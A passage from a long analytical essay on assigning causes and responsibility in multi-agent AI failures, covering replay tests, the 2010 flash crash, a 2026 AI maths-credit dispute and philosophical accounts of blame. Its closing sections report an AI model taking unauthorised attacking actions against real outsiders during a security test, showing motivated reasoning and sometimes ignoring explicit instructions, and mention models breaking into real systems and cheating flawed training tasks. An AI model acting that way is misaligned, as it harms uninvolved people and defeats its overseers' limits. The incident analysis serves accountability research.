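| One shared control | 1,911 | 3,612 |
| A separate control for each step | 3,640 | 6,880 |

Large effects take far fewer reruns to detect. If a correction raises success from 5% to 55%, about ten reruns per group are enough. Replay is therefore practical for confirming an obvious blunder, but measuring a partial contribution takes many more reruns, and partial contributions are often what people dispute when several agents are involved. The three reruns in DoVer and five in *ReplayRCA* can be enough to estimate averages over many failures, but are seldom enough to establish the cause of a single failure.

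Testing fewer steps saves reruns. Cha, Weon and Kang (2026), in *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces*, trained a small model to predict which events replay would find most influential. On types of trace absent from its training data, its top five predictions included 93% of those events, compared with 73% for a simpler scoring formula. Testing five events instead of 20 would cut the 1,911 reruns to 546. But the training labels came from removing one event at a time, so the model would learn to miss a pair like A and B, where each makes the other unnecessary.

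### What replay cannot restore

Rerunning the system with one change assumes that the restored run otherwise matches the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, found that this assumption can fail unnoticed even in a simulated environment. They saved 24 states of a simulation whose tools sometimes failed at random, restored them, and verified that each restored copy matched its saved state exactly. The copies still behaved differently from the live run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of the 24 when tools failed 20% of the time.

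This happened because software draws its "random" numbers from a long fixed sequence, and the saved state omitted the current position in that sequence. Five copies of the same state always agreed with one another, so comparing them could not reveal the error. Saving the position fixed it. The test did not involve a language model, and the differences never changed whether the task succeeded, so it is unclear how often such errors would affect an attribution. Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose comparing an unedited replay with the live run and reporting how often the two agree. They found no such figure for DoVer or the other replay methods they examined.

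Engineers can fix an incomplete snapshot, but they have less control over a model that another company hosts. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent one hosted model identical requests with the same random seed, and none of four repeated responses matched the original. Websites can also respond differently during replay. In one of Luan and colleagues' cases, Wikipedia answered the agent's request in the original run but rejected it during replay because of a limit on requests.

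Actions with lasting effects are even harder to replay. Feeding an agent the recorded message "payment prepared" does not prepare a payment. If engineers replay A's entry this way and then let the rest run live, the payment tool may contain nothing for H to approve. A test copy of the payment tool avoids this problem, but engineers cannot restore the bank or the fraudster to an earlier state. Shah excludes real tools with side effects for this reason, and the back office in *ReplayRCA* is simulated, so the clearest replay results come from settings unlike those in which people argue over losses.

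People cannot be returned to an earlier state either. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) edits one of a chatbot's replies and then plays back the user's later messages exactly as recorded. This isolates the effect on the chatbot, but a real user might have responded differently to the new reply. The company would face the same problem if it wanted to know whether a clearer approval screen would have led H to refuse. H's recorded approval was a response to the old screen, and H cannot be retested fairly because H now knows about the fraud. The company could test the new screen on other staff who don't know about the fraud to estimate how often reviewers catch such a forgery, but this would not show what H would have done that afternoon.

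### A repair is not a finding of fault

Even a perfect replay with thousands of reruns would show only that a change was enough to prevent the failure. Canale and Soulis describe an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40. Either making it read the policy or correcting the amount repairs the run. They accept both answers because an operator mainly needs a correction that works, and they say finding where a failure began requires separate labels. *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026) likewise records the earliest error separately from whether a given intervention helps.

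Changing a step can fix the outcome even if that step contained no mistake. DoVer edits only the orchestrator's messages, so it might repair a run with a broken PDF reader by telling the agents to find a web page instead. The repair would be in the orchestrator, although the fault was in the reader. With the forged payment, a call to the supplier before H's approval might save the money in every rerun. The company would then have good reason to introduce such calls, but whether anyone should have made one that day depends on what their job required.

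## What changes when there are thousands of components?

Replay works best when one change makes a large difference to the outcome. In a system with thousands of agents, changing one of them usually makes only a small difference, and the random behaviour of the others hides it.

### One agent's effect against everyone's noise

Suppose a company measures the total profit from N agents, and an engineer wants to know whether changing one agent adds an amount d to it. Each agent's contribution also varies randomly between runs, with a standard deviation of d, the same size as the effect. Independent variations partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the total grows with the square root of N. For profit, which is an amount and not a success or failure, the sample-size formula for replays becomes

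n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2Nd² / d² ≈ 15.7 × N

where n is again the number of runs in each group.

| Agents | Noise in the total, compared with the effect | Runs per group |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 times as large | 63 |
| 1,000 | 32 times as large | About 15,700 |
| 10,000 | 100 times as large | About 157,000 |

The agent still adds d to the total profit, but the noise in that total has grown. Measuring the average profit per agent doesn't help, because dividing by N shrinks the effect and the noise by the same factor.

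The calculation assumes that contributions add up, that every agent is equally noisy, that the change does not affect the noise, and that the agents vary independently. Independence is the most doubtful assumption, since copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. If the noise in every pair of agents has a correlation of only 0.01, a system of 10,000 agents requires about 15.8 million runs per group.

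Reusing random draws can reduce these numbers a lot. The engineer runs the system in pairs, with and without the change, and gives every agent the same random draws in both runs. Subtracting one total from the other then removes most of the noise. If the two totals have a correlation of r, the test needs 15.7 × N × (1 − r) pairs. With r = 0.99, that is about 1,570 pairs for 10,000 agents. If only the changed agent's noise differs between the two runs, 16 pairs are enough for a system of any size.

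Reusing the same random draws in both runs works less well when agents read one another's messages. Once the changed agent sends a different message, the others read different text, and the same draws can lead to different replies. The two runs then diverge, and their correlation r falls. A hosted model may also ignore the seed, as Pakhomov and Nijkamp found.

Engineers can instead change many agents at once. If k agents receive the same change and their effects add up, the combined effect is kd and the number of runs needed falls by a factor of k². Changing 100 agents out of 10,000 would take 16 runs per group. Engineers may therefore be able to measure the effect of a new model version or a shared instruction in a very large system, even when measuring the effect of one agent is impractical.

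### Outcomes that no single component produces

All of this arithmetic assumes that effects add up, and in a large system they often don't.

In 2011, the biologist Michael Eisen noticed two Amazon booksellers each asking more than a million dollars for a book about flies. One seller, profnath, kept its price at 0.998 times bordeebook's, and bordeebook kept its price at 1.271 times profnath's. Each full round of updates raised both prices by about 27%, and bordeebook's reached $23.7 million. The two sellers formed a **feedback loop**, in which a component's output returns to it as input. The rise depended on both rules. If profnath had charged 0.75 times bordeebook's price, each round would have lowered both prices, because 0.75 × 1.271 is less than 1.

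In a **cascade**, an error spreads from one agent to the next. If each agent that accepts a false claim passes it to 0.5 others on average, an error reaches an average of two agents, including the first. At 0.9 it reaches ten, and above 1 it can reach most of the system. An investigator looking for a terrible mistake behind a disaster may therefore find only an ordinary one.

**Thresholds** can reduce each component's individual effect to zero. Suppose a server crashes when it receives more than 1,000 requests in a second, and 1,500 agents each send one. Removing any one request would not prevent the crash, so no agent passes the but-for test. Each agent's degree of responsibility is 1/500, because 499 others would have to hold back before its request became decisive. Its Shapley share is 1/1,500.

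**Correlated errors** have a similar effect. Suppose 1,001 copies of a model vote on whether an invoice is genuine, and each accepts 10% of forgeries. If their errors were independent, a majority would almost never accept a forgery. If they all accept the same forgeries, the majority accepts 10% of them. Replacing any one copy would not change the outcome, but replacing the shared model could, so it is more useful to attribute the outcome to the model. Buying models from several suppliers may help less than expected. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both answered a question wrongly on one leaderboard, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

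### When is "the interaction" an explanation?

The interaction between two components is the effect of changing both, minus the effects of changing each one alone. It can therefore be large even when changing either one alone has no effect.

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, measured an interaction effect among German fuel stations that appeared to have adopted pricing software. In areas with two competing stations, profit margins rose only if both had adopted it. The researchers inferred adoption from changes in how the stations set prices, so they may have misclassified some stations. Attributing the higher margins to the interaction is still informative here, because the claim could have turned out false and a regulator can use it to focus on places where both competitors use such software.

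Investigators can rarely run the same comparison in a system of 10,000 agents, which has almost 50 million pairs, so they usually have to propose a mechanism instead. A useful mechanism specifies which components react to which, under what conditions, and what would break the link, as the booksellers' two multipliers do. An explanation like "the complexity of the system caused the loss" isn't useful because it would fit almost any loss.

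People can also still be responsible when harm results from an interaction. Somebody at bordeebook could have set a maximum price, and whoever launched the 1,500 agents could have limited their requests. Reid and colleagues use the category of diffuse causation for cases where many reasonable actions add up to harm, but it is appropriate only after someone has asked who controlled the links between those actions.

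### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and then recovered most of the loss within minutes. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was about 9% below the previous day's close. Much of the investigation concerned the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index. About 15,000 accounts traded it that day, many of them through software.

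The two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, published a joint staff report that September, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. In its account, the sequence began at 2:32 p.m., when a fund company started a programme to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The company's algorithm was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and soon sold them on, often to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the algorithm sold faster. In one 14-second period, these traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings.

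At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Prices then began to recover, although the sell programme ran for several more minutes, which is good evidence that the selling alone was not enough to cause the crash. The regulators report that the same company had previously sold a similar quantity over more than five hours without a comparable crash, which suggests that the speed of the selling mattered. But this is only one comparison, and traders were already nervous on 6 May.

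Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, used records that identified the account behind each E-mini trade. They classed 16 accounts as high-frequency traders and found that their trading pattern did not change when prices fell. An earlier version of the paper concluded that the traders had not triggered the crash but had made prices more volatile. A method that looks for unusual behaviour would miss such a contribution, because the traders behaved as usual.

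In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from home in west London, with spoofing, which means placing orders intending to cancel them. The CFTC alleged that his software put close to $200 million of downward pressure on the E-mini for over two hours, until about 2:40 p.m., and contributed to the order imbalance behind the crash. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to wire fraud and spoofing. Neither offence requires proof that he caused the crash, so no trial tested that claim.

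News coverage often presented these accounts as rival answers, but most of them can be true together:

| Pair of claims | Can both be true? |
|---|---|
| The sell programme started the fall; high-frequency traders amplified it | Yes |
| High-frequency traders sold during the fall; their trading pattern did not change | Yes |
| The sell programme was a cause; Sarao's orders made the market more fragile | Yes |
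| The crash would have happened without Sarao's orders; it would not have happened without them | No |

Sarao's software stopped before the steepest part of the fall, which is evidence that it wasn't the immediate trigger, but its earlier effect on other traders may have lasted. Nobody can rerun the trading in 15,000 accounts without his orders to find out whether it did.

### Who gets credit for the Navier–Stokes proof?

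A recent dispute over credit also involves thousands of components. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Whether their solutions can "blow up", with speeds becoming infinite, was one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million award. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that they can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a group of about 10,000 agents found the proof roughly 88 hours after the effort began.

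Dividing the credit among those agents is not realistic. They sent 2.7 million messages while solving the problem, and OpenAI's staff used Codex, the company's coding tool, to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them to other groups. TechSpot quotes the researcher Dan Roberts comparing this to a bumblebee carrying pollen. Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* reports OpenAI's estimate that a similar effort would cost a customer $15 million. If the noise calculation above applied, testing one agent would take about 314,000 runs, which would cost about $4.7 trillion at that price.

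The public argument is about two people outside the system: Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, a rival AI company. They had been working together on the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 August | Buckmaster and Alpöge obtain a blowup of the Euler equations under a smooth force |
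| 28 August | OpenAI begins training the model it later uses |
| 1 September | OpenAI hears a rumour that two Millennium problems have fallen, and starts work |
| 5 September | OpenAI's agents find the Navier–Stokes proof |
| 7 September | Buckmaster and Alpöge publish |
| 8 September | OpenAI publishes |

Buckmaster is concerned because he and Alpöge had put all their drafts into Codex, and he knew of almost nobody else using their approach. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* quotes him as saying that he asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on those sessions and got no answer. He adds that he doesn't know whether OpenAI used their data and isn't accusing anyone.

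OpenAI replies that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before publication, and that the proofs differ significantly. It gave different groups of agents all four official versions of the problem, including the two that allow an outside force. Its agents had also solved the Euler problem with no outside force, which Buckmaster and Alpöge had not yet done. OpenAI recognises their priority on the forced Euler result and does not intend to claim the prize.

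Nobody disputes that rumours of a solution prompted the attempt. TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, confirmed this. OpenAI later connected the rumours to Buckmaster and Alpöge, but whether their work also influenced the mathematics is still disputed.

The resemblance between the proofs is weak evidence that it did. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* describes the Navier–Stokes proof as similar in method to Buckmaster and Alpöge's. But both teams relied heavily on published work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, and OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet. Two teams that start from the same papers may well produce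 similar proofs. Hours before OpenAI's announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao wrote that Buckmaster and Alpöge's variant was highly likely to extend to Navier–Stokes (Tao, 2026, in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*).

A peculiarity that appeared in both the unpublished drafts and OpenAI's proof, but not in the published papers, would be much stronger evidence. Anyone looking for one would have to examine both OpenAI's written proof and its computer-checked proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the two do not correspond. OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

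OpenAI has only partly ruled out that the mathematicians' prompts influenced its system through training. On 8 September, it wrote that it could not rule out that "de-identified data" from their use of its products had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. The next day, it told the *New York Times* that Buckmaster's Codex prompts "over the last two months" could not have influenced the system in any way, including through training. This denial is substantial because that period includes the August breakthrough. However, it does not cover Buckmaster's earlier prompts, although the collaboration had lasted about a year, and does not mention Alpöge's.

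Some of the missing facts should be easy to establish. The ones TNW lists are which products and plans the two men used, whether OpenAI could train on their data, and what the agents' logs contain. Clubic's *OpenAI accusé d'avoir doublé des chercheurs sur un problème mathématique hors norme* explains that the type of account matters because OpenAI trains on data from individual accounts unless the user opts out, but not on data from business accounts. Woit (2026), in *A Modest Proposal*, also asks for the prompts, their dates and the training data. Dated logs could show when the idea of using a force first appeared and what the agent had just read. If it had just read Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers, and the drafts were never in the training data, the case that the drafts influenced the mathematics would be very weak.

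OpenAI says it offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge its prompts. But it withheld the prompts from a later release, against its own advisory group's recommendation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. In November, Im still considered the claims of influence plausible despite the denials (*The Million-Dollar Question of AI-Driven Research*, 2026).

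Records could rule out influence more easily than they could prove it. Finding the drafts in the training data would show only that the model could have learned from them. To find out whether the drafts made a difference, OpenAI would have to retrain the model without them and rerun the agents, probably many times, because a single run could fail to find the proof by chance.

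## How do separate owners and human operators complicate attribution?

The argument over the Navier–Stokes proof has lasted partly because OpenAI holds most of the relevant records and the people asking for them work elsewhere. Companies that use agents will often face the same difficulty. Suppose the company that paid the forged account uses one firm's payment tool and bought agents A and B from a second firm, which runs them on a third firm's model. Each firm holds part of the record and may have good reasons not to share it.

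### Records that belong to different firms

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, sort the possible causes of an incident into three groups. Some lie in the system itself, such as its training data. Others lie in the circumstances, such as a malicious instruction hidden in a web page, and others in the agent's handling of the task, such as misunderstanding a request. To tell these apart, investigators need activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools the agent used. For the forged payment, no single firm has all of that:

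| What investigators need | What they could learn from it | Who probably holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | What A and B read before entering the account | The agents' supplier and the model's provider |
| System documentation | Which instructions and model version the agents ran on | The agents' supplier and the model's provider |
| Access to the system | Whether A would do the same again | The model's provider |
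| Tool information | Which entry the payment tool acted on | The payment tool's vendor |

A company may have only the agents' outputs, and the tests in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* showed that this makes the faulty step harder to find.

Records also go out of date. If the provider has updated the model since the payment, engineers who replay the run are testing a different model. A might now flag the forged account, but engineers would learn little from that about why the old version accepted it. A supplier that fixes a fault quickly may therefore remove the best way to prove the fault existed, unless it keeps a copy of the old system.

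Agents from outside the company are even harder to trace. If the forged details came from another firm's agent, the log might contain only an email address, with nothing to connect it to a person or a business. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* proposes identity binding, which would supply that connection. But it would work only if the other firm had adopted it too, and a fraudster has no reason to do so.

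Firms can also have legitimate reasons for refusing to hand over logs. The logs contain suppliers' bank details and employees' emails, and a model's provider may regard the model's hidden instructions and written reasoning as trade secrets. Redaction protects this information, but it can remove the passage that explains what the agent did.

Even a firm that wants to find everything can miss some of its own records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests. The search found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Staff came across that set in August while assembling material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts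 and found no other incidents as serious.

METR got its access by contract. According to Anthropic, the agreement covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information. It runs for eight weeks and can be extended. A company that has lost $60,000 is unlikely to get such terms from its model's provider without going to court.

### From a record to a share of responsibility

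Suppose all the firms did share their records. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, propose a way to turn them into responsibility shares. By "explicit provenance" they mean records, kept continuously, from which one can calculate each party's contribution and sometimes stop a run before it does lasting harm. The calculation goes roughly as follows:

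1. Link each component to the party that developed, deployed or maintained it.
2. Estimate each party's causal contribution. This is the probability of the harm in the actual run, minus its probability if that party's decisions were removed or neutralised.
3. Decide whether each party could reasonably have foreseen the harm. The standard is what an informed actor in that role should have anticipated, so a firm cannot escape by keeping itself ignorant.
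4. Give the parties that could have foreseen it shares in proportion to their contributions, and the others nothing.
5. Assign whatever remains to institutions that could have closed the gap, for example through certification or monitoring, and failed to. All the shares then add up to 1.

Step 2 applies leave-one-out credit to firms. If different firms supplied A and B, each supplier has a contribution of zero because the other's agent was also at fault, and the company that employs H has a contribution of 1. If one firm supplied both agents, its contribution would also be 1. Hu and colleagues include a condition meant to stop contributors from hiding behind a system's complexity, but it applies only to parties whose measured contribution is above zero, so it doesn't cover the separate suppliers.

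The later steps leave even more undecided. Suppose that, in the case with one supplier, both the supplier and the company could have foreseen the fraud. Their contributions are equal, so their shares must be too. Giving each firm 0.5 and institutions nothing meets every condition, but so does giving each firm 0.3 and institutions 0.4. The formula doesn't determine which split to use, and the difference is $12,000 for each firm.

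The proposal also lets analysts score responsibility on several dimensions, such as law and professional duty, and combine the scores using weights. Suppose a supplier scores 0.8 on law and 0.2 on professional duty. Weighting law three times as heavily as professional duty gives a combined score of 0.65, and reversing the weights gives 0.35. Hu and colleagues ask analysts to record the weights, which at least lets the other side see how the score was calculated.

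They also acknowledge that the causal contribution in step 2 is a theoretical anchor that investigators can only approximate, for example through replay. Better records would make that approximation more accurate, and might show which firm maintained the software when three firms could each plausibly claim or deny it. Records would help less with step 3. A complete log can show that H had nine seconds to look at the payment, but somebody still has to decide whether a careful person would have noticed the forgery in that time.

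### Many hands

Dennis Thompson, a political theorist, described a similar difficulty in government in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He called it the problem of many hands, because so many officials contribute to a policy that it is hard to say who is responsible for it. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her examples is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Its failures involved programming errors, missing hardware safeguards and inadequate testing, and different people were responsible for each. Nissenbaum added that software firms further weakened accountability by claiming ownership of their programs while disclaiming liability for them.

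Thompson argued that an official who knowingly contributes to a wrong is responsible for that contribution, even if many others contributed and somebody else would have done the same. This is a good answer to the firm that supplied A if it points to B in its defense. The argument establishes that the firm bears some responsibility, but not how much.

Shared records would help when several people did something wrong and outsiders cannot discover who did what, but not with diffuse causation, where every action was reasonable and there is no fault to find. Nissenbaum's remedies include strict liability, which makes a producer pay without proof of fault but does not identify who was to blame.

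### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias made a stronger claim in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) than that responsible people are hard to identify, as they are in Thompson's cases. He argued that when a machine keeps learning, there may be nobody whom it is fair to hold responsible. In his view, people are responsible for a machine only if they can control it, and the manufacturer of a learning machine cannot predict what it will do, while the operator cannot fully control it.

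One objection is that people who choose to deploy a machine they cannot predict can be held responsible for taking that risk. Anyone who puts an agent in charge of supplier invoices should expect it to receive forged ones, even if nobody could have predicted exactly what A would write in response. The company and its supplier can therefore be held responsible for having no check that would catch the forgeries.

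The objection is weaker when the kind of harm was also unforeseeable, or when the deployer took every reasonable precaution. Then there may be nobody at fault. But nobody is at fault in many accidents that involve no learning machine either, so it is unclear whether AI creates a new kind of gap. Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), argues that people have several ways of holding one another responsible, including demanding an explanation, and that some remain available even when nobody was in full control. A victim may reasonably reply that an explanation is a poor substitute for having someone to blame.

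### The nearest human

In practice, people often fill the gap by blaming the person closest to the failure. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone" in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, she argues, the human operator absorbs the blame despite having had little control, which protects the technology and its makers. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators misread the state of a valve, partly because a light on their panel indicated only that the valve had received a signal to close, not that it had closed. H would be in much the same position when approving payments from a screen that omitted the account details.

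But some operators deserve much of the blame they get. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona. US accident investigators found that the safety operator had been looking at her phone throughout the trip. They gave her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate oversight of its operators as a contributing factor. Prosecutors charged the operator but not the company. That seems lopsided, since Uber knew that people stop paying attention to automation that usually works, but the operator had a brake and a clear duty to watch the road. Calling someone a moral crumple zone assumes that they had little control, which is often disputed.

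### Measuring the human's part

Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, apply a measure of human causal responsibility called ResQu, short for "responsibility quantification". It is based on entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. In general, ResQu takes the uncertainty left in the outcome once the automation's part is known, and divides it by the total uncertainty. When the automation makes a recommendation Y and the human's choice X settles the outcome, the formula is

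responsibility = U(X | Y) / U(X)

where U stands for entropy. (Entropy's usual symbol is H, which here already means the approver.)

Suppose a program recommends approving half of all payments and refusing the other half. A reviewer follows 90% of the recommendations of each kind. The reviewer then approves half of the payments overall, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Once the recommendation is known, there is a 0.9 chance of one choice and a 0.1 chance of the other:

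U(X | Y) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469

A reviewer who follows 90% of the recommendations scores about 0.47, and one who follows 99% scores about 0.08. Overruling one recommendation in ten gives almost half the maximum score, so the score is not the fraction of decisions that the human changed.

In laboratory experiments by Douer and Meyer, people classified items with help from automated systems of differing ability. Douer and colleagues report that the ResQu model predicted both how much responsibility people actually took on and how much they thought they had. People also tended to hold somebody else more responsible than themselves in the same situation.

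Douer and colleagues then applied the measure at a cheese factory in Israel. A sensor there alerts the control room when a milk container is empty, and the operator presses a button to flush it with detergent. About one alert in 4,000 is false. Flushing a full container costs about 5,040 shekels on average, and leaving the control room to check an empty one costs about 750. Operators thought they could judge for themselves whether a container was empty about 90% of the time.

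The sensor is so reliable that an operator should follow it even when he suspects it is wrong. The chance that the container is empty is then still 99.8%, so flushing has an expected cost of about 11 shekels, compared with about 748 for checking. An operator who follows the best policy always does what the sensor indicates, so his choice adds nothing to it and his ResQu score is zero.

The researchers next described a case to five people with different jobs at the factory, in which an operator obeyed a false alert during a busy shift and ruined 10,000 shekels' worth of milk. The control-room operator thought the action was mostly correct and that the operator bore little responsibility. The shift supervisor, the quality manager and the chief financial officer held the operator fully responsible, and a production worker took a similar view. Five people are too few to support a general conclusion,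 but their answers fit the pattern Elish describes, and in this case the operator's lack of influence could be calculated.

The managers argued, however, that the operator could have called the supervisor, who had filled that container half an hour earlier. A score of zero depends on which actions the analyst thought to include, and this calculation included only flushing and a 15-minute inspection. A quick call would have been worth making if the operator suspected a false alert and the call cost less than about 11 shekels. If the operator had no suspicion, the call's expected saving was only 0.14 shekels, and the managers were probably judging with hindsight.

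### Does ResQu reward random dissent?

A reviewer who tosses a coin for every payment gets the maximum score, because the recommendation then reveals nothing about the choice. This seems perverse, and other cases make the problem clearer:

| How the reviewer treats the recommendations | ResQu score |
|---|---|
| Follows all of them | 0 |
| Follows 90%, overruling only those that are wrong | 0.47 |
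| Follows 90%, overruling at random | 0.47 |
| Tosses a coin every time | 1 |
| Does the opposite every time | 0 |
| Approves everything | Undefined (0/0) |

Suppose the program is right 90% of the time, whichever option it recommends. A reviewer who overrules only its mistakes gets every decision right. One who overrules it just as often, but at random, gets the same score despite being right only 82% of the time, which is worse than the program alone.

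Part of this objection rests on a misunderstanding. ResQu measures how much a person affects outcomes, for better or worse, and someone who overrules a good program at random does affect them. The theoretical version can also be defended because it calculates what a rational person would do, given the consequences of each choice and that person's ability, and such a person never dissents at random. This makes it useful for designing a job, because a score near zero is a warning that the human will be a reviewer in name only.

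Neither defence works for a reviewer who always does the opposite of what the automation recommends. That reviewer determines every outcome but gets a ResQu score of zero, because anyone who knows the recommendation can predict the choice. ResQu therefore measures how unpredictable the human's choices are given the automation's output, which is a poor substitute for whether the human could have changed the result.

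The same fault affects blame. If H approves 99 of every 100 payments regardless of the recommendation, H's choices don't depend on the recommendation, so the score is 1. The credit method COMA gave the same careless approver only 0.01 of the blame. Because ResQu averages over many decisions, it cannot show how much H contributed to the one payment that went to the fraudster. A regulator should avoid setting a minimum score for human oversight, since a company could meet it by telling reviewers to refuse some payments at random.

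### The test incident of July 2026

In July 2026, while the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI models could attack computer networks, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took harmful actions against real people and organisations unconnected to the exercise. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unauthorised actions in ten of 122 runs with seven models. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

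Both organisations could study the transcripts, but AISI held the information about how the test was set up, and Anthropic held the information about how the model was trained. They agreed that a few researchers on each side could read the complete transcripts and a larger group could read redacted ones. In October they published separate analyses. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, calls these a joint review. AISI describes Anthropic's analysis as independent, although the two organisations discussed their findings while working on them. METR is to carry out a third review.

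**Test settings.** To measure what the models could do at their most capable, AISI had deliberately left the internet open and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. AISI says these choices enabled the behaviour "to some degree". Some tasks also contained errors that made them look impossible to solve within the rules, but these errors cannot fully explain the behaviour, because the model behaved the same way in some runs where the instructions were adequate. Anthropic maintains that its usual safeguards would have blocked the conduct immediately, according to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026).

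Anthropic's emphasis changed after AISI disclosed the incident. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes the company calling that day for a broader conversation about how to evaluate agents safely. By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed this and some similar incidents to a failure of operational security and two faults in the company's models: a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, and motivated reasoning, which here means interpreting evidence in whatever way allows the task to continue. In October, Infobae reports, Anthropic described part of the model's conduct as a severe form of dishonesty but added that the model had pursued only the task it was given.

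AISI's researchers also suspect the model of motivated reasoning. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's poor arguments about whether its target was real all favoured carrying on. The researchers think training may have rewarded this habit, but they can't check without more information about the training.

**Human decisions.** AISI admits that it had accepted the risk of open internet access for earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". It had no monitoring designed to watch the runs live, and it had not told the models to stay away from outsiders. Anthropic reports that its automated checks had flagged some training tasks as flawed, for instance because a model could pass them by cheating, but human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the warnings. When Anthropic deliberately trained another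 model on 80 such tasks, that model behaved worse in simulations than the company's released ones. This is good evidence that flawed tasks can produce such behaviour, but Anthropic claims only that they may have contributed to it in Mythos 5. To find out whether they did, it would have to retrain Mythos 5 without them.

### One incident, two sets of replays

Both organisations replayed the most serious run with simulated tools, and their main results appear to conflict. Järviniemi and colleagues edited the model's notes to add up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the target was a real person outside the exercise. With all 16 added, the model still went ahead in all 25 replays. According to Infobae, Anthropic found that a warning about harm to real people reduced the share of replays in which the attack began, from 83% to 13%.

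The starting points probably explain much of the difference. Anthropic gave that warning before the attack began, whereas AISI restarted the model when it was about to carry out a plan it had already prepared. Anthropic's later replays fit this explanation. Once an attack was under way, the model stopped by itself in 2% of replays, and in only 5% when it received explicit evidence that real people were involved. A reader who saw only one set of replays might conclude that warnings are useless, or that one sentence from AISI would probably have prevented the incident. When AISI added a direct instruction not to attack, along with the 16 pieces of information, the model went ahead in 3 of 25 replays. AISI emphasises those three, which matter to anyone relying on instructions for safety, but the other 22 matter more for attribution because they suggest that the lack of a clear prohibition made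 a difference.

| Change to the test | Who controlled it | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| A newer Anthropic model | Anthropic | Attack begins in 0–13% of replays instead of 83% |
| A warning before the attack begins | AISI | Attack begins in 13% of replays instead of 83% |
| No internet access | AISI | The model cannot reach outsiders |
| Usual safeguards switched on | AISI, with Anthropic's permission | Safeguards block the conduct, according to Anthropic |

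Any of these changes would probably have prevented the incident, so all four conditions roughly pass the but-for test. If we assume for simplicity that each was strictly necessary, Shapley credit assigns 1/4 to each condition, so Anthropic gets 1/4 and AISI gets 3/4. If the analyst instead treats the two organisations as the components, each gets 1/2.

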